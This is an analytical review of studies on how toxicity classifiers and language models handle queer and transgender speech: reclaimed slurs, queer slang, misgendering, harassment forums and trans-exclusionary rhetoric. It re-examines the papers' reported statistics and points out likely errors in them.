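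The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the tweets of white nationalists and prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts.

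When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective missed when usually offensive words meant something else in LGBTQ speech. In one of their examples, which Díaz and colleagues reproduce, the drag queen Darienne Lake called someone a misogynist slur while congratulating them on appearing on *American Idol*, and the full tweet is clearly not an attack.

Other people had this problem too. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined a sample of comments that Perspective scored high but that the study's participants did not find toxic. Profanity accounted for 82% of the sample, including a mild complaint about "Damn cultural colloquialisms". Another 4% were compliments in negative words, such as "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing". Some of the drag queens' high scores were therefore probably due to a penalty that applies to anyone who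 swears cheerfully. But if one community uses swearing and mock insults more than others, the same penalty affects that community more.

The comparison with white nationalists is weaker evidence of over-moderation than it seems, because platforms act on individual posts, and an account's average score is a poor guide to how many of its posts cross a threshold. In the invented example below, the account with the higher average would have no posts removed.

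| Account | Scores of its 100 tweets | Average | Tweets above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag queen | 90 at 0.10, 10 at 0.95 | 0.185 | 10 |
| White nationalist | 100 at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The comparison also can't show that the drag queens' scores were too high. Perspective measures mainly tone, so a low score for a white nationalist who writes in calm, tidy prose may be accurate even if the tweets are hateful. A better measure would be the share of each account's harmless tweets that a site would flag at a given threshold.

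The study found that a number of accounts belonging to contestants on the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*, but not all of them, ranked as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. People who cite the study sometimes make this finding broader. Dorn and colleagues' summary, for example, omits that only some accounts ranked this way, so it sounds like a result about drag queens in general. Drag performers are not a sample of transgender people, although some are transgender, and Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since the study.

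### How QueerReclaimLex works

Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex, a test specifically for reclaimed slurs, and asked transgender and non-binary people what counts as harm.

The researchers started with about 3 million tweets by roughly 3,000 Twitter users who listed non-binary pronouns. Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) had already found that this group's tweets had above-average toxicity scores. From the 3 million, the researchers picked tweets that used an LGBTQ+ slur, apparently without contempt, and that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They then removed the slur from each tweet, which left 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another … coworker" and "intergenerational … friendships are soooo important".

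The researchers then filled every gap with each of eight words, producing 872 sentences. Five of the words refer to people who don't fit gender norms, from "femboy" to two harsh slurs for transgender women. The other three are "queer", an anti-gay slur and an anti-lesbian slur. The team also tried slurs for non-binary people, but most didn't fit the sentences grammatically.

Every QueerReclaimLex template comes from a tweet that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so Detoxify was bound to perform poorly on the set. Perspective's results may be skewed too, since Detoxify learned from data that Perspective's makers released. Error rates on QueerReclaimLex therefore don't measure how often either tool misjudges queer people's tweets in general. Swapping words in the templates also creates sentences that nobody posted. A person who wants another "queer" coworker might never replace that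 word with a slur for transgender women.

Six transgender or non-binary people, recruited through the network Queer in AI, labelled the sentences, with two people judging each one. They labelled each sentence as harmful, harmless or uncertain, first assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to and then assuming that the writer didn't. They also noted whether the text itself implied an in-group writer, as the word "us" does in "Not all … do coding and stuff, some of us are actually really dumb".

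Four of the six annotators described themselves. All four identified with "queer", but only one with the best-known slur for transgender people. Given how much people within these communities disagree about particular slurs, six other annotators might have labelled some sentences differently.

Under the labellers' written definition, a post by an outsider was harmful if it met any of nine criteria. These included using a slur pejoratively, attacking, negatively stereotyping or trying to silence a minority, criticising one without a well-founded argument, and promoting hate speech or violent crime. A post by any writer was also harmful if it caused someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism.

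The labellers judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the writer was in-group and 82.4% when the writer was out-group. Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm, which excuses group members from nine of the eleven criteria, so the gap only partly reflects how transgender and non-binary people hear the same words from different speakers.

The labellers considered how a slur was used as well as who used it. They were more likely to judge an in-group post harmful when the writer applied the slur to somebody else or to a whole group, and they never did so when the writer recalled someone using it. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled someone else using it, discussed it or spoke up against it.

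They agreed with each other on 83% of sentences with an in-group writer and 69.5% with an out-group writer. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 sentences that one person called harmful and the other harmless, so the scores below leave out the sharpest disagreements. The paper reports an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which seems too high for a raw agreement of 76.7% on three labels. The team may have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one person is uncertain.

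### Five classifiers and three prompts

The researchers tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that are now well out of date: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2, and Mistral. The language models received three kinds of prompt. The first contained the definition of harm and the post. The second also stated whether an in-group or out-group member wrote the post. The third added four worked examples with explanations, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In one example, a transgender person recalls a customer who refused to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" was serving. According to the explanation, it isn't harmful for a transgender person to describe being the target of a slur.

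| Model | Precision, in-group writer, text only | Precision, in-group writer, with examples | Recall, out-group writer, text only | Recall, out-group writer, writer stated | Recall, out-group writer, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 31% | 64% | 80% | 53% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 81% |
| Mistral | 24% | 32% | 32% | 20% | 49% |

When GPT-3.5 received only the text, more than four in five of its flags on posts by supposed group members were mistakes. It caught about two-thirds of the harmful posts by supposed outsiders, while the older classifiers Detoxify and Perspective caught 47% and about 28%. The Perspective figure is inferred from its precision and F1 scores.

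Some of the errors in the text-only results were unavoidable. A model that receives only the text gives each sentence one score, which the researchers mark against two sets of answers, one for each supposed writer. For most sentences the two answers differ, so the model must get one wrong. Dorn and colleagues conclude that models implicitly treat all online speech as an outsider's. That fits the many false alarms, but a model that did this should have caught far more of the out-group harm than these did.

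The results from prompts that identified the writer as a group member or an outsider are therefore more revealing, and they are mixed. LLaMA 2's recall on out-group harm rose from 54% to 80%, but its precision on in-group posts barely changed, from 19% to 18%. It evidently became stricter with outsiders but no more lenient with group members. GPT-3.5 caught more out-group harm, and its F1 implies that its in-group precision rose from 18% to at least 24%. Mistral also wrongly flagged fewer in-group posts, but it caught less out-group harm when the prompt stated that an outsider wrote the post. With the worked examples, in-group precision reached 31% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for LLaMA 2, but GPT-3.5 then missed nearly half of the out-group harm.

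Even the models' good F1 scores on out-group posts are lower than a program would get by flagging every post. Labellers judged 82.4% of these posts harmful, so such a program would have a precision of about 82%, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.90. The best model's F1 was about 0.8. The models had learned to flag more outsiders' posts, but there is little sign that they could pick out the harmless minority, such as quotations and counter-speech.

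Dorn and colleagues also tested how much the scores depended on which slur filled the gap. They used a linear regression, which predicts each score from the slur alone:

predicted score = average score for a baseline slur + adjustment for the slur in this sentence

The R² of such a regression is the share of the variation in scores that the slur explains. It was at least 0.19 for all three language models when they received only the text, and it fell as the prompts gave more context. The models gave their highest scores to sentences with the anti-gay slur or either of the two harsh slurs for transgender women, whatever the rest of the sentence said. For the labels people gave the same sentences, the R² was at most 0.05, so even the harsher slurs made little difference to their judgments. An R² of 0.19 still leaves about four-fifths of the variation to other causes, so the models' scores did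 not depend on the slur alone.

### The clearly in-group posts

The paper's most quoted result is that every language model, under every prompt, had an F1 of 0.24 or less on the 464 posts whose text makes clear that a group member wrote them. Dorn and colleagues describe this as the models' poorest performance. It makes the models seem nearly useless on the posts with the best clues about who wrote them.

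But F1 depends heavily on the share of posts that are harmful. The paper's recall figures for this group are all multiples of one-fifteenth, rounded to two decimals (0.93 is 14 out of 15, and 0.87 is 13 out of 15). The simplest explanation is that only 15 of the 464 posts, or about 3%, were harmful. With so few harmful posts, false alarms far outnumber correct flags even when the false alarm rate is modest.

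The false positive rate avoids this problem. Dorn and colleagues don't report it, so the figures here are estimates from their precision and recall, not results from the paper. For GPT-3.5 with the text only, the calculation goes as follows:

- Its recall of 0.93 means that it caught 14 of the 15 harmful posts.
- Its precision of 0.05 means that those 14 were 5% of its flags, so it flagged about 280 posts.
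- That leaves about 266 wrong flags among 449 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 59%.

The paper rounds precision to two decimals, so each estimate has a range. A printed precision of 0.05 could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055.

| Model and prompt | Harmful posts caught, out of 15 | Estimated false positive rate | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 14 | 59% | 54–66% |
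| Detoxify | 9 | 48% | 43–55% |
| LLaMA 2, text only | 13 | 45% | 42–50% |
| Mistral, text only | 11 | 28% | 26–30% |
| Perspective | 7 | 18% | 17–19% |
| LLaMA 2, with examples | 11 | 15% | 14–16% |
| Mistral, with examples | 5 | 5% | about 5% |

GPT-3.5 with examples is missing because the paper's figures for it conflict. A precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.73 give an F1 of about 0.18, but the paper prints 0.23. The model's false positive rate was about 22% or 15%, depending on which number is the misprint.

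A moderator who used GPT-3.5 in this way would take action against most of the harmless posts, even though the writers had made clear that they belonged to the group. But the models did not all fail equally. Mistral with examples had the highest F1, 0.24, and wrongly flagged only about one harmless post in 20. Its F1 was low because there were so few harmful posts and it missed ten of them. With the same error rates, GPT-3.5 would have had an F1 of about 0.74, instead of 0.10, on a set in which half the posts were harmful.

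The claim that models did worst on clearly in-group posts also looks doubtful. The printed figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts among all those with a supposed in-group writer, compared with 59% among the clearly in-group ones. The models may even have picked up some of the clues that the writer was in-group, though the paper's numbers are not fully consistent, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Precision would have fallen in any case, because the share of harmful posts dropped from 15.5% in the full set to about 3% in the clearly in-group posts.

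All these rates come from templates that each appear up to eight times with different slurs. The 464 posts might therefore represent only about 60 independent tweets, and a couple of awkward templates could have produced all 15 harmful posts. Detoxify's 48% is inflated for the reason already given. Perspective's 18% is lower partly because it flags less in general, as its poor recall on out-group posts shows.

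### Guessing who wrote the post

The prompts in QueerReclaimLex state who wrote the post. A platform might try to do the same if the writer's identity matters so much, but it seldom knows that identity.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an attempt to infer whether the writers of Italian and Spanish tweets belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. A language model first estimated how likely this was from each tweet and the user's profile. The researchers trained a second, smaller model on these estimates to recognise signs of membership, and combined it with a model trained to detect hate speech. The combined model's performance was statistically comparable to that of a strong baseline that did not estimate the writer's identity.

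It could also bring new harms. A platform that infers who is queer would hold a list that many users have good reason to fear, like the colour-coded accounts of Shinigami Eyes. And if a rainbow flag in a profile lowered a post's score, harassers would quickly add one. Newer models haven't solved the problem. Chance and Chang found in 2026 that no system in their audit reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs.

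### Queer slang and the data that trains language models

Most queer slang contains no slurs. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected real sentences containing more than 500 queer slang terms, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), to see how software handles them.

The researchers took the terms from glossaries and searched for them in Reddit posts, podcast transcripts and film and television subtitles. Most of the 197,958 sentences they found used a word in its everyday sense, as in "I read a great book yesterday". The language model GPT-5 Mini picked out likely slang uses, and people then labelled 5,973 of them. The final set has 3,405 sentences that the labellers judged harmless. The first author labelled most of them alone, but 33 volunteers checked a sample, and their agreement with the author about what was harmful was moderate to high.

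Since every sentence in the set is harmless by this standard, any toxic label is a false positive. Veloso and colleagues ran two classifiers with a threshold of 0.5. The first, trained on Jigsaw's comments, is part of the filter for Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. It labelled 7.81% of the sentences (about 266) toxic. The second, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate, labelled 31.16% (about 1,061) toxic.

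These are better estimates for everyday queer speech than those from QueerReclaimLex, because nobody chose the sentences for their high toxicity scores. But the set covers many rare terms, so it doesn't reflect how often people use each one. There is also no matching set of straight people's slang, so the figures can't show how much of the problem is specific to queer speech rather than common to all informal talk.

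Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some other terms scored just as high, including "drag family" (a group of performers who support each other) and a compliment formed from a misogynist slur. Many of the affected terms came from Black and Latino drag communities, so the errors probably do the most harm to people whom moderation already treats badly for other reasons.

False positives in a training data filter can affect everything a language model later does, whereas on a social media site each one removes a single post. Developers gather huge amounts of text from the web and use classifiers to discard what looks toxic. If harmless queer speech is discarded along with the abuse, the model has fewer examples of people using these words in a friendly way. A platform may then use that model to moderate posts, so the old classifier's errors can carry over to the model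 that replaces it.

The damage this does depends on what else the filter removes. Suppose a web crawl contains 1,000 sentences with a certain slur, 400 of them reclaimed uses and 600 abuse.

| Filter | Reclaimed uses left | Abusive uses left | Reclaimed share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Removes 90% of both | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Removes 30% of reclaimed uses and 90% of abuse | 280 | 60 | 82% |

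The first filter reacts only to the word, so it leaves the model with a tenth of the friendly examples and the same unfavourable mix of friendly and abusive uses. The second makes many mistakes but gives the model a much better picture of how group members use the word. A false positive rate of 8% or 31% alone therefore doesn't show that filtering makes a model worse. We'd also need to know how much real abuse the filter catches in sentences with the same words.

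Veloso and colleagues compared small language models trained on 25 mixtures of text, which gives some evidence of what models learn from different mixtures but doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. They measured how well each model predicted the sentences in SLAyiNG, in bits per byte, where lower is better. They also measured anti-queer bias with WinoQueer, a test based on the concerns of LGBTQ+ people.

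Models that were better at predicting queer slang tended to be more biased. The correlation between bits per byte (lower means better prediction) and bias was weak, at −0.34, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. The team suspects that training data with more queer slang also contains more stereotypes, often from outsiders. If so, removing such text may make a model less biased but worse at predicting queer slang.

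The researchers then gave one small model, OLMo-1B, extra training on their harmless slang. Its predictions of queer slang improved and its bias score fell for every group in WinoQueer, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between better slang predictions and less bias. But Veloso and colleagues don't report a control model with extra training on other harmless text, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional training itself. Nor did they train two otherwise identical models with and without the toxicity filter, which would have directly tested how much the filter matters.

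## Hostile posts that contain no insult

Software that flags a slur used affectionately can also miss a cruel post written in ordinary words. Suppose somebody taunts a transgender woman by replying to her selfie with "41%", a dogwhistle about suicide. Transgender people who recognise it would call it harmful, and gender-critical readers have no reason to defend it, since it makes no claim about sex. By itself, though, it probably isn't incitement under human rights law.

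Somebody else comments about a transgender woman, "He looks lovely in that dress." This is harmful by transgender people's standard, but accurate on the gender-critical account. If the woman is a private adult, the comment breaks Meta's rules only when she reports it.

Another comment is about transgender people in general: "Funny how keen they all are to work in primary schools." It hints that they molest children. Transgender people would call that harmful. Meta still bans calling them sexual predators as a group, so a moderator who understood the hint might remove the comment.

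None of these invented comments contains a rude word, and a toxicity classifier learns mostly from rude words. If the crowd workers who rated the training comments didn't know what "41%" means, they marked comments containing it as harmless, and the classifier learned to do the same. Jigsaw could correct an inflated score for "gay" by adding friendly sentences containing the word to the training data, but adding more comments containing "41%" would make this error worse unless someone who knows the code labelled them.

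Misgendering is even harder for classifiers to detect. "He" is about as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, so the word by itself is almost no evidence of abuse. When someone calls a trans woman "he", the rest of the sentence doesn't help either, because it doesn't show that she uses "she".

### Misgendering depends on facts outside the post

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MisgenderMender*, measured how often software misses misgendering. They collected 3,790 texts about 30 well-known transgender and non-binary people from X, YouTube and language models. Three crowd workers labelled each text after reading a short profile giving the person's pronouns and any former name. The workers found misgendering in 81 of the 1,199 X posts and in about 22% of the YouTube comments (352).

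The researchers then tried several detection methods. They used Perspective with a threshold of 0.75. They also wrote a crude rule that flags any text containing a former name or a gendered word that doesn't fit the person's profile. Finally, they gave GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, the profile, instructions and five worked examples.

| Method | Recall on X | Precision on X | Recall on YouTube | Precision on YouTube |
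|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 2.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 24.0% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 43.2% | 15.7% | 26.6% | 30.6% |
| Word rule | 96.3% | 22.7% | 93.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 53.5% | 90.6% | 80.5% |

Perspective's toxicity score flagged 2 of the 81 misgendering posts on X. It flagged misgendering only when the writer was also rude in some other way, so it missed the comment "It's a she!!" about Chaz Bono, a transgender man. Its accuracy on the X posts was 91.6%, lower than the 93.2% a program that flagged nothing would have scored.

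The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Perspective never received the profiles. But the most useful result is how much the profiles helped. A very simple word rule found nearly all the misgendering because it had the facts about each person. Its weakness was precision. It flagged a comment that called Bono "a lovely man with a deep understanding of woman's difficulties" because it contained the word "woman".

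Even with better language models, a platform would need a list of its users' pronouns and former names to detect misgendering. Hossain and colleagues surveyed 33 people in the United States who were not cisgender or had changed the gendered terms they use. More than three-quarters wanted software to detect misgendering, but only about half wanted it to correct social media posts automatically, and slightly more wanted it to hide or delete them. Some feared that such a list could out people or help harassers find them, and that a faulty detector would censor posts about transgender people instead of protecting them. The sample is small, but these fears are reasonable.

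Sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, fails for related reasons. In *She'll Never Be a Man*, Sevilla Requena (2024) compared human labels with those of the open-source program Flair on 400 tweets about two transgender public figures, and found that the labels differed on 163. One tweet used a transgender man's former name, called him "a talented, inspiring and beautiful young woman" and said he was now a "depressed ghost". Flair labelled this tweet positive but labelled one defending him negative, perhaps because it contained the phrase "has never been a woman".

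Of the 279 tweets that people labelled negative, 208 misgendered their target. Sevilla Requena takes this as evidence that misgendering goes with hostility. It probably does, but labellers had instructions to consider whether a tweet respected the person's gender identity when they judged its sentiment, so the instructions themselves created some of the link.

### Abuse on a harassment forum

Talas, Leigh and Hutchings (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, studied posts that almost anyone would consider harmful, taken from an English-language forum with more than 17 million posts. The forum's users collect information about people they dislike, many of them transgender. The researchers don't name the forum, partly to avoid becoming targets themselves.

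Of 1,591 forum posts labelled by hand, 708 were judged abusive or toxic. Perspective gave the abusive posts higher scores on average, but it still scored a considerable share of them very low. Length may explain part of this. The forum's posts average more than 1,000 characters, and an earlier study by Talas and Hutchings found that Perspective processed only the first 501. The users also have their own slang, which probably doesn't appear in Perspective's training data.

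Some of the most dangerous posts contain no abusive language. Publishing someone's street address and legal name (doxxing) requires no rude words, but it can lead a harasser to their home. A call for harassment can be as bland as a remark that a person's website still has many pages to archive.

Talas and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers for posts about transgender people, doxxing, abuse and calls for harassment, then ran them on the whole forum. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.65 for posts about transgender people to 0.86 for calls for harassment. The shares below come from the counts they report.

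| Classifier's label | Posts about transgender people | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or toxic | 81% | 36% |
| Call for harassment | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Doxxing | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The direction of these differences is believable, but their size is uncertain. The researchers point out that users of the forum often refer to transgender people with slurs. A slur makes a post easier to recognise both as abuse and as a post about a transgender person. In testing, the classifier for transgender targets found only about 59% of the relevant posts. If it mostly missed the ones without slurs, the 81% figure is too high.

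### Finding TERF users and TERF arguments

Hostility is much harder to define when it takes the form of an argument. In *The subtle language of exclusion*, Lu and Jurgens (2022) tried to detect both trans-exclusionary radical feminist (TERF) arguments and the Twitter users who make them.

To find the users, the researchers began with a block list that transgender women and activists had compiled. Opponents had responded with their own block list of "transactivists and transcultists", which the researchers used as their sample of trans-friendly users. They added a random sample of English speakers. After dropping accounts they couldn't read, they had 8,631 users from the activists' list, 14,827 trans-friendly users and 11,510 from the random sample.

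The researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find tweets about gender and transgender people. These made up only 7.4% of what the blocked users wrote. The researchers then trained a BERT model to recognise which of these tweets came from blocked users. It correctly identified 92% of the blocked users' tweets, but it also misidentified about 45% of other people's tweets as coming from blocked users.

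A single tweet was therefore poor evidence of its writer's stance. The final classifier combined up to 100 tweets per person with the list of accounts they followed, and its F1 was 0.93. The list alone predicted a person's stance slightly better than the tweets alone (F1 of 0.86 versus 0.85).

The classifier wrongly labelled 1.3% of the trans-friendly users and 1.9% of the random ones. Even these low rates could produce mostly false accusations on a whole platform. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users belong on the block list. The classifier, with its recall of 90%, would find 900 of them and also label about 19,000 other people, although a few of those might be people the list's authors had missed.

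Lu and Jurgens labelled 580 tweets on the topic themselves, looking for three kinds of argument: bad-faith arguments, concerns about transgender women in women's sport, and biological reasons for not counting transgender women as women. They put 34% of the tweets in one of these categories, and agreed moderately on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53). One tweet they found ambiguous read, "Gender is a form of oppression, which only serves the patriarchy." A radical feminist might mean that only sex is real, while a non-binary person might mean that nobody should have to be a man or a woman.

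| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the labelled tweets | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Perspective was hardly better than chance at ranking TERF arguments above other tweets on the topic (AUC 0.52). Lu and Jurgens conclude that such rhetoric is unlikely to be flagged, though by their recall figure Perspective flagged 43% of the TERF arguments. Its problem was that it flagged other tweets about gender nearly as readily, presumably including some by transgender people answering those arguments. A site that lowered the threshold to catch more of the arguments would also catch more of the replies.

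All three rows are rough estimates because the test set was a tenth of the data, about 58 tweets, of which perhaps 20 contained a TERF argument. F1 and alpha are on different scales, so RoBERTa's F1 being above the labellers' alpha does not support the researchers' suggestion that its result was near the best possible.

RoBERTa's mistakes show how much a reader must infer to arrive at the labels. It missed a tweet complaining about how easily a government can sideline women's rights. Lu and Jurgens had labelled the tweet as TERF rhetoric, and it may well have been, but someone angry about abortion law could have written the same tweet.

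### What to do with a TERF detector

Lu and Jurgens oppose using their tools to ban people automatically or add them to block lists. They warn that someone wrongly labeled could lose friends, and that a ban can push people into isolated places where their views harden. They also think many of these users are feminists who direct a real fear of male violence at the wrong people, and that some could change their minds.

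They prefer restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through dialogue instead of punishing the offender. Ideally, they would have a transgender person who meets a stranger online get a warning and a few of the stranger's posts, then decide whether to talk, block or leave. Software might also suggest a harmless topic to start with. More than nine-tenths of the blocked users' tweets were about other things, so there should be many such topics.

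This proposal is humane, but it leaves the hard work to the people under attack. Few reconciliations seem likely to begin when software labels one party with a word she considers an insult. The tool would also record people's beliefs, which is what got Shinigami Eyes into trouble in Norway.

The researchers recognise that activists could misuse the tool to drive people off a platform, and that gender-critical users could run their own posts through it and reword them until they passed. The researchers decided to publish anyway because transgender people already sort posts by hand, which takes a lot of time and requires reading many hostile posts.

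### TIDEs, a classifier built on transgender people's labels

Good training data on transphobia was scarce. A 2022 research competition invited teams to detect homophobia and transphobia in YouTube comments, but its English data had only 13 comments labelled transphobic (according to Lameiro and colleagues), too few for a model to learn much from.

TIDEs is much larger, with 3,479 posts that Lameiro and colleagues gathered from four platforms. They and their transgender and non-binary annotators labelled 1,572 of the posts transphobic, using the broad codebook that also covers some political opinions. They chose the sources to include conservatives, gender-critical feminists and people who are only casually hostile. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model trained only on the other three platforms.

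| Platform | Posts collected | Number | Labelled transphobic | Labellers first disagreed | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social | Posts containing "transgender" | 990 | 86% | 10% | 43% |
| Tumblr | Posts with gender-critical and related tags | 873 | 53% | 29% | 53% |
| YouTube | Recent comments on transgender creators' videos | 727 | 19% | 9% | 71% |
| Reddit | Posts from transgender, LGBT, political and hostile forums | 889 | 14% | 14% | 27% |

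Nearly half of the labellers' 543 initial disagreements were over content from Tumblr. Gender-critical writing was evidently hard to label even for transgender readers who knew its vocabulary, so it is probably hard to classify automatically too.

The main model, a version of the language model DeBERTa, was trained on 80% of the posts. On a test set of about 348 other posts, it had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.81. A logistic regression that only counted words had an F1 of 0.77. Lameiro and colleagues attribute the gap to transphobia too covert for word counts to detect. But the gap is only four points, which suggests that most of the transphobia DeBERTa detected was recognisable from vocabulary.

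DeBERTa did best on Tumblr and Truth Social, where hostile posts were common, and worst on YouTube and Reddit, where it missed more hostile posts. YouTube and Reddit are more like the platforms where most people would want to use the model.

The results were far worse when the researchers left a whole platform out of training. On Truth Social, YouTube and Reddit, the model was less accurate than a program that always chose the platform's most common label, and on Tumblr it was only as accurate. Its Reddit scores are what we would expect if it had labeled almost every post transphobic, although they also imply a higher share of transphobic posts than the dataset contains. Anyone who wants to use TIDEs on X or Bluesky should therefore test it there first.

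For now, Lameiro and colleagues recommend the classifier only for flagging posts. They plan a browser extension that lets users report posts the classifier missed, because hostile slang changes too fast for a fixed dataset to keep up.

### A probable slip in the TIDEs results

The TIDEs paper also reports that Perspective's toxicity score had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.59 at a threshold of 0.1, the best of those the researchers tried. These figures, which don't fit the rest of the table, would mean that Perspective misses a lot but is right about nine times in ten when it flags something.

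If a table gives accuracy, precision and recall, a reader can work out what share of the test posts must have been transphobic. Call that share s. The classifier misses s × (1 − recall) of all posts. It flags s × recall ÷ precision of them in total, of which s × recall are correct, and the remainder are false alarms. Adding the misses and the false alarms gives the error rate:

1 − accuracy = s × (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

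For DeBERTa, the bracket is 1 − 1.48 + 0.83, or about 0.35, and the error rate is 0.18. So s is 0.18 ÷ 0.35, or about 51%. The other rows work the same way.

| Row | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of transphobic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, as printed | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 51% |
| Logistic regression, as printed | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 52% |
| Perspective toxicity, as printed | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 79% |
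| Perspective toxicity, figures exchanged | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 51% |
| Perspective identity attack, as printed | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 59% |
| Perspective identity attack, figures exchanged | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 50% |

If all the classifiers were tested on the same posts, the share should be the same in every row. Swapping precision and recall in both Perspective rows makes it the same, to within rounding, so somebody most likely switched them by accident. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Lameiro and colleagues have not confirmed it. They might instead have misprinted the accuracies or scored Perspective on different posts, but neither would explain why the same swap makes both rows match the others. The F1 scores can't show whether precision and recall were switched, because F1 is the same either way.

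The exchange would reverse the conclusion about Perspective. Of the 348 test posts, about 178 would be transphobic and 170 would not. With a recall of 0.91, Perspective would catch 162 of the transphobic posts. With a precision of 0.59, it would flag about 275 posts in total, including about 113 of the 170 that are not transphobic, or two-thirds of them. Its F1 of 0.72 would be barely better than the 0.68 that a program would get by flagging every post.

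To catch polite transphobia with Perspective, a site would then have to set the threshold so low that it also flagged most other posts on the subject. This fits the near-chance result on TERF arguments. The threshold problem is also a reason to read the original figures with care, since a 2026 paper using the same dataset has already reprinted them unchanged.

### The word "transgender" again

*Employing Neo-Psychometric Natural Language Processing in Classification of Anti-Trans Social Media Posts* (Przyłuska and Biesaga, 2026) found that the word "transgender" predicts the label in TIDEs better than any other word. It occurs 895 times in the transphobic posts and 152 times in the others. The collection method must largely explain this, since every Truth Social post had to contain the word and 86% of those posts were transphobic.

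A model trained on TIDEs can learn that "transgender" is a sign of transphobia. Lameiro and colleagues give two examples of DeBERTa's false alarms, both containing the word. One is the question "You are transgender, right?" and the other condemns the Nazis' persecution of transgender people. So a classifier built to protect transgender people may penalise them for naming themselves. Early versions of Perspective made the same mistake with "gay".

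Przyłuska and Biesaga tried to avoid this by comparing posts with statements from psychologists' attitude surveys. They used 70 statements. Some are about transgender men and women, and the rest measure sexism or beliefs about whether biology or society makes men and women different. An existing language model converts each post and each statement into a list of 384 numbers, scaled so that every list has length 1. The similarity between post a and statement b is then

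similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₈₄b₃₈₄

The similarity score is 1 if the two lists are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Each post gets 70 of these scores, and a simple classifier learns which combinations are associated with transphobia. A researcher can look up which beliefs a flagged post resembled, which is difficult with DeBERTa.

The best version had an F1 of 0.79 in a single run, close to DeBERTa's 0.81. Its average over 100 random splits of the data was 0.76, which is the more reliable figure. The average stayed at 0.76 when the researchers dropped the 24 statements that mention transgender people. They argue that dropping these statements reduces the risk of bias against the word "transgender".

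It may do so, but the test doesn't establish it, because the posts still contained "transgender". The word affects a post's 384 numbers whatever statement the researchers compare the post with. A better test would delete the word from the posts, or add harmless posts that contain it, and then count the false alarms.

### Nine narratives on YouTube

Channon and Mathieson (2025), in *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube*, went furthest in treating ordinary-sounding opinion as hostility. They collected the top comments on the ten most popular videos from each of five channels. The channels belong to the British campaigner Kellie-Jay Keen and the American commentators Matt Walsh, Ben Shapiro, Candace Owens and Blaire White, who is a transgender woman. The dataset contained 49,005 comments, including 5,450 labelled by hand for training.

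Their classifier flagged 7,965 comments, about 16%, as likely transphobic. The researchers read these and sorted their content into nine narratives, then counted keywords to estimate how common each was.

| Narrative | Share of keyword matches | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Children | over 36% | Schools, doctors or parents are harming children |
| Definitions | over 33% | A woman is an "adult human female" |
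| Women's rights and safety | almost 13% | Transgender women threaten women's spaces and sports |
| Mental health and disability | over 5% | Being transgender is an illness |
| Misgendering and pronouns | 3.5% | Mockery of people's pronouns |
| Religion | 3.45% | God made only men and women |
| Transphobic terms | about 2.5% | Slurs and other labels |
| Detransition | just under 2% | People will regret transitioning |
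| Conspiracy | under 1% | Elites or drug companies promote transition |

Slurs appeared in only about 150 comments, and hardly anyone called for violence. Channon and Mathieson suggest that YouTube removes such comments, or that people have learned not to post them. A filter for rude words would have missed nearly all the hostile comments they describe.

The paper's figures are quite uncertain. It reports an F1 of 0.922 for the classifier but doesn't describe a separate test set, so that score may be too high. The 49,005 comments include the ones used to train the classifier. The researchers also say that it tended to label any comment about transgender people as transphobic and struggled with conspiracy theories and deliberate misgendering. Misgendering is probably much more common than 3.5%, because the labellers often couldn't tell whom a comment was about without the video.

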